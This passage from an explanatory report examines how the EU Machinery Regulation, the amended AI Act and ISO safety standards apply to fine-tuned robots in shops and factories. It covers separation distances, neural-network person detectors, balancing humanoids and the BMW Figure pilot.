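Most fine-tuning would not meet the second condition, because a company that sells a robot for customers to fine-tune has plainly foreseen it. The company's risk assessment should then cover the later software changes it expects. It can't inspect every customer's workplace, so in practice it has to set limits, such as a maximum load or a ban on hot liquids. A customer that goes beyond those limits is doing something the company did not plan.

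| What the shop does | Who has the manufacturer's duties? | New assessment under the regulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes on its own shelves, within the maker's limits | The robot's maker | No |
| Goes beyond the limits, but needs no new guard, protective device or stability measure | The robot's maker | No |
| Goes beyond the limits and has to connect a new person-detecting scanner to the safety controls | The shop | Yes, usually by the shop itself |
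| Does the same with a self-evolving person detector that it trained itself | The shop | Yes, with a notified body |

The second row is a weak point because the test depends on the kind of remedy, not on how badly someone could be hurt. If the shop teaches the robot to hand over hot soup, customers face a new risk of scalding. But if the remedy is a lid on the cup, the safety control system stays the same, so on a literal reading the modification is not substantial. Separate workplace law still requires the shop, as an employer, to assess the risks to its staff.

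The threshold for becoming the manufacturer is lower for dealers: an importer or distributor crosses it by changing a product in a way that might affect compliance. A dealer that fine-tunes robots before delivery could take on duties that a shop making the same change to its own robots would not have. A company that builds a machine for its own use is its manufacturer from the start. This would include a factory that combines arms, grippers and cameras into a packing cell, as Siemens did.

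A shop that does become the manufacturer must assess the risks, compile the technical documentation, keep it for at least ten years and declare on its own responsibility that the robot complies. The regulation sets safety goals and procedures, but it doesn't specify a number of test attempts or automatically require a new test of the policy at each site. In the case in the table's first row, a robot tested in one shop can legally start work in the next with different weights and shelves.

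### The AI Act after July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing before the latest amendments took effect, explain that AI in a machine is high-risk if it is either a safety component or itself the regulated product, and the product also needs an outside assessment. A robot with learned movements but conventional safety functions would usually not need that assessment, so its AI would not count as high-risk.

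Lawmakers then moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. Only a few AI Act articles still apply to machines, including the rule that classifies them and a new rule that lets member states allow supervised tests in real conditions. The Commission must write the other requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those adopted under the AI Act as evidence of compliance, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

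Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the change for leaving a two-year gap. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI fails to detect a person, with no record to show why. Machinery would have faced this gap even if it had stayed under the AI Act, because the same law postponed the high-risk duties for products still under that Act to 2 August 2028. The greater danger is that the Commission finishes the new rules late or makes them weaker. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) likewise concludes that the effect will depend on what the new requirements contain.

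The forklift example is also only partly right about records. From January 2027, machines with self-evolving control systems must be able to record the decisions of their safety software, and the data must be kept for a year. But the records are only for proving compliance when a national authority asks for them, so the driver might still never learn what went wrong.

Patrol robots that identify people by their faces can also fall under the AI Act because remote biometric identification is on a separate list of high-risk uses. The rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027. Moving machinery out of the main regime does not take these robots off the list.

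### Limits that do not depend on the policy

The main engineering standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. The new edition treats the ability to work safely alongside people as a property of the whole application rather than of the robot. An arm that is safe with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a knife, so the engineers who install it have to assess the tool, the task and the workplace together.

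One common protection slows or stops the robot when a person gets too close. In simplified form, the distance it needs is

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + c

Here v_h is the person's walking speed, usually taken as 1.6 metres a second, and v_r is the robot's speed. The safety system takes time t_r to react, and the robot takes time t_s and distance b to stop. The margin c allows for sensor errors and an outstretched arm. With a robot speed of 1 metre a second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, a braking distance of 0.15 metres and a margin of 0.2 metres, the result is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres.

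The formula does not include the policy, so 1.09 metres is still enough even if fine-tuning changes every weight in the network, as long as the safety controller enforces the same top speed. This makes the distance calculation much easier to transfer between workplaces than a success rate.

It doesn't carry over completely, though. If heavier crates in the new job double the stopping time and the braking distance, the robot needs 1.72 metres. A tall shelf may also hide a customer from the scanner until the customer is closer than that. Someone has to check both at the new site, but they can use a tape measure and a stopping test instead of thousands of attempts at the task.

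Another protection allows contact but limits its force. A 2016 technical specification, whose content went into the new ISO 10218, limits the force of a robot pressing on a person to 140 newtons for the hand and 65 newtons for the face. These values are meant for adult workers, so they are a poor guide for a shop where a child's head may be level with the gripper.

A fence is simpler than either, but it rules out many jobs that general-purpose robots are meant to do. At the Commission's April meeting, France objected that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risks, would allow alternatives where physical guards are impractical. France considers this incompatible with the Machinery Regulation, and the group agreed that the draft needed more work.

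BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, shows why separation matters even when a trial goes well. Two Figure 02 humanoids worked there in an 11-month pilot, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). They placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in over 1,250 hours, according to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. BMW Group concludes that humanoids can safely do precise, repeatable work in real production.

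Even if nobody was hurt in the 1,250 hours, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the injury rate at about one every 420 hours, which no factory would accept. The record alone therefore can't establish that the robots are safe. Barriers and partitions can provide the missing assurance, because a robot that moves wrongly behind a closed partition may bend a piece of metal but can't reach a worker. Because the robots worked behind a partition, those hours are also weak evidence of how they would behave among people.

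The next project will use the successor robot, Figure 03, which has soft components meant to make it safer and will do sequencing work in the plant's logistics area, according to BMW's Torka. If people and vehicles pass through that area more often than through a welding station, BMW can't reuse the body shop's safety case unchanged.

### Robots that have to balance

A humanoid needs power to stay upright, but the Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut the energy to its motors once it has stopped. A balancing robot would need to use the exception, which allows the power to stay on if the machine monitors that it is standing still.

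Existing standards don't fully cover mobile robots that balance actively. BSI, the British standards body, points out that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, says most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or naturally stable.

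The ISO 25785-1 standard is meant to fill the gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft, which means experts are still reviewing the text. The standard covers legged and wheeled robots, with or without arms, but only in industrial workplaces, so it would not apply to a balancing humanoid in a supermarket.

### When the detector is a neural network

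A simple laser scanner slows the robot for a pallet just as it does for a person. A camera with a trained network can tell the two apart, so the robot slows less often. But this puts machine learning inside the safety function, which the rest of the approach tries to avoid.

NVIDIA sells a platform for this purpose, Halos for Robotics. Its computer has a "safety island" with its own power, clock and connections, physically separate from the processors that run the AI. In one configuration, the software also keeps AI programs and safety-critical functions in separate virtual machines, so that a crash in one should not stop the other. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building the platform into its own system for detecting people.

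NVIDIA describes the safety island as capable of SIL 3, a level that allows less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Engineers calculate such figures from component data and self-checks, because testing them directly would take 30 million hours without a failure. The figure covers failures of the electronics, but not how often a network running on a working chip overlooks someone crouching behind a trolley.

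A detector trained on warehouse staff in bright vests may miss a child in a dark coat. The same kind of distribution shift that makes a robot drop things would then disable its protection against hitting people. Moving the detector to a new site therefore requires new evidence, just as moving the policy does, and a failure could be more serious. The dispute over the meaning of "self-evolving" matters most for these detectors, because it decides whether a notified body has to examine one with frozen weights. The same question would arise if a company relied on a trained policy monitor to protect people.

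If the network can only add stops to those of a conventional scanner, the robot is no more dangerous than with the scanner alone, even when the network misses a person. If the network can also cancel the scanner's stops when it classifies an obstacle as a pallet, one misclassification can injure someone. Letting it cancel stops saves more time, so companies will be tempted to allow it.

NVIDIA also offers a design that uses cameras mounted in the building to monitor the workplace. These can see around a shelf that blocks the robot's own view. But a robot that moves to another building loses this part of its safety function until someone installs and checks new cameras there.

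ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to set out how engineers can justify using AI in safety functions. NVIDIA, which has a leading role in the work, calls it an emerging standard. Companies often help write the standards for their own products because they have the expertise, but NVIDIA's role gives it an interest in requirements that its own product, Halos, can meet. An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, distinguishes AI that existing safety methods can handle from AI that needs additional measures. A deep network that recognises people is hard to place in the first group, because nobody can list in advance everything it might fail to recognise.

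### The wrong bottle and the hot drink

The pharmacy robot could hand over the wrong bottle while staying within its speed, force and distance limits. The Machinery Regulation does little to address this risk either, because it defines an exposed person as someone in a danger zone in or around the machine, which excludes a patient who takes the wrong tablets at home.

The regulation covers hot drinks, since it requires steps to prevent injury from hot materials and prohibits a robot from dropping what it is holding. The usual limits don't meet these requirements, because coffee scalds at any arm speed and an emergency stop may spill it. A lidded cup, or a hatch that opens only after the robot has put the cup down, would protect customers better than a lower speed limit.

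Missed faults are harder to classify. Under the amended AI Act, a system used only for quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A robot that inspects tablet computers for scratches is therefore not a safety component, but one that checks brakes for loose screws arguably is, even if both run the same model. Retraining a robot for a new product could therefore change its legal status even if its hardware stays the same.

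Engineers can avoid trusting the policy in these cases too. A barcode reader can check each medicine before a hatch opens, and a scale can detect a missing part. Such checks don't depend on how the robot learned to move, and a barcode reader works much the same in another shop. However, engineers have to design a check for each kind of mistake, whereas one distance limit protects against many different movements.

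### Factory rules and shop rules

The Machinery Regulation covers both factories and shops, but different engineering standards apply to each. ISO defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. The tablet line in Nanchang where AGIBOT's G2 worked met that definition, but the convenience store did not. Moving the robot from the line to the store would therefore change which standard applies, even if its hardware and weights stayed the same.

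For shops, that standard is ISO 13482, on service robots. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a revision that covers personal and commercial settings, is still listed as unpublished. A separate draft of rules common to both kinds of robot, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, assumes that service robots may meet people of any age or ability. A factory can train its staff, mark the floor and exclude visitors, while a shop has to protect a toddler who runs towards the robot. The preamble to the Machinery Regulation similarly says that if a machine normally serves consumers, its designers should allow for their lack of experience with it.

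The United States has no general equivalent of the CE procedure for workplace robots. Federal law makes the employer responsible for a safe workplace, and companies commonly follow R15.06, the national version of ISO 10218. A US employer therefore has safety duties even if the robot's maker still counts as its manufacturer. China has national standards based on earlier editions of ISO 10218 and ISO 13482, and a voluntary certificate for robots called the CR mark. A Chinese robot with the CR mark still has to meet the Machinery Regulation before anyone can sell it in Europe, and the importer has to check that the maker has done the assessment the regulation requires.
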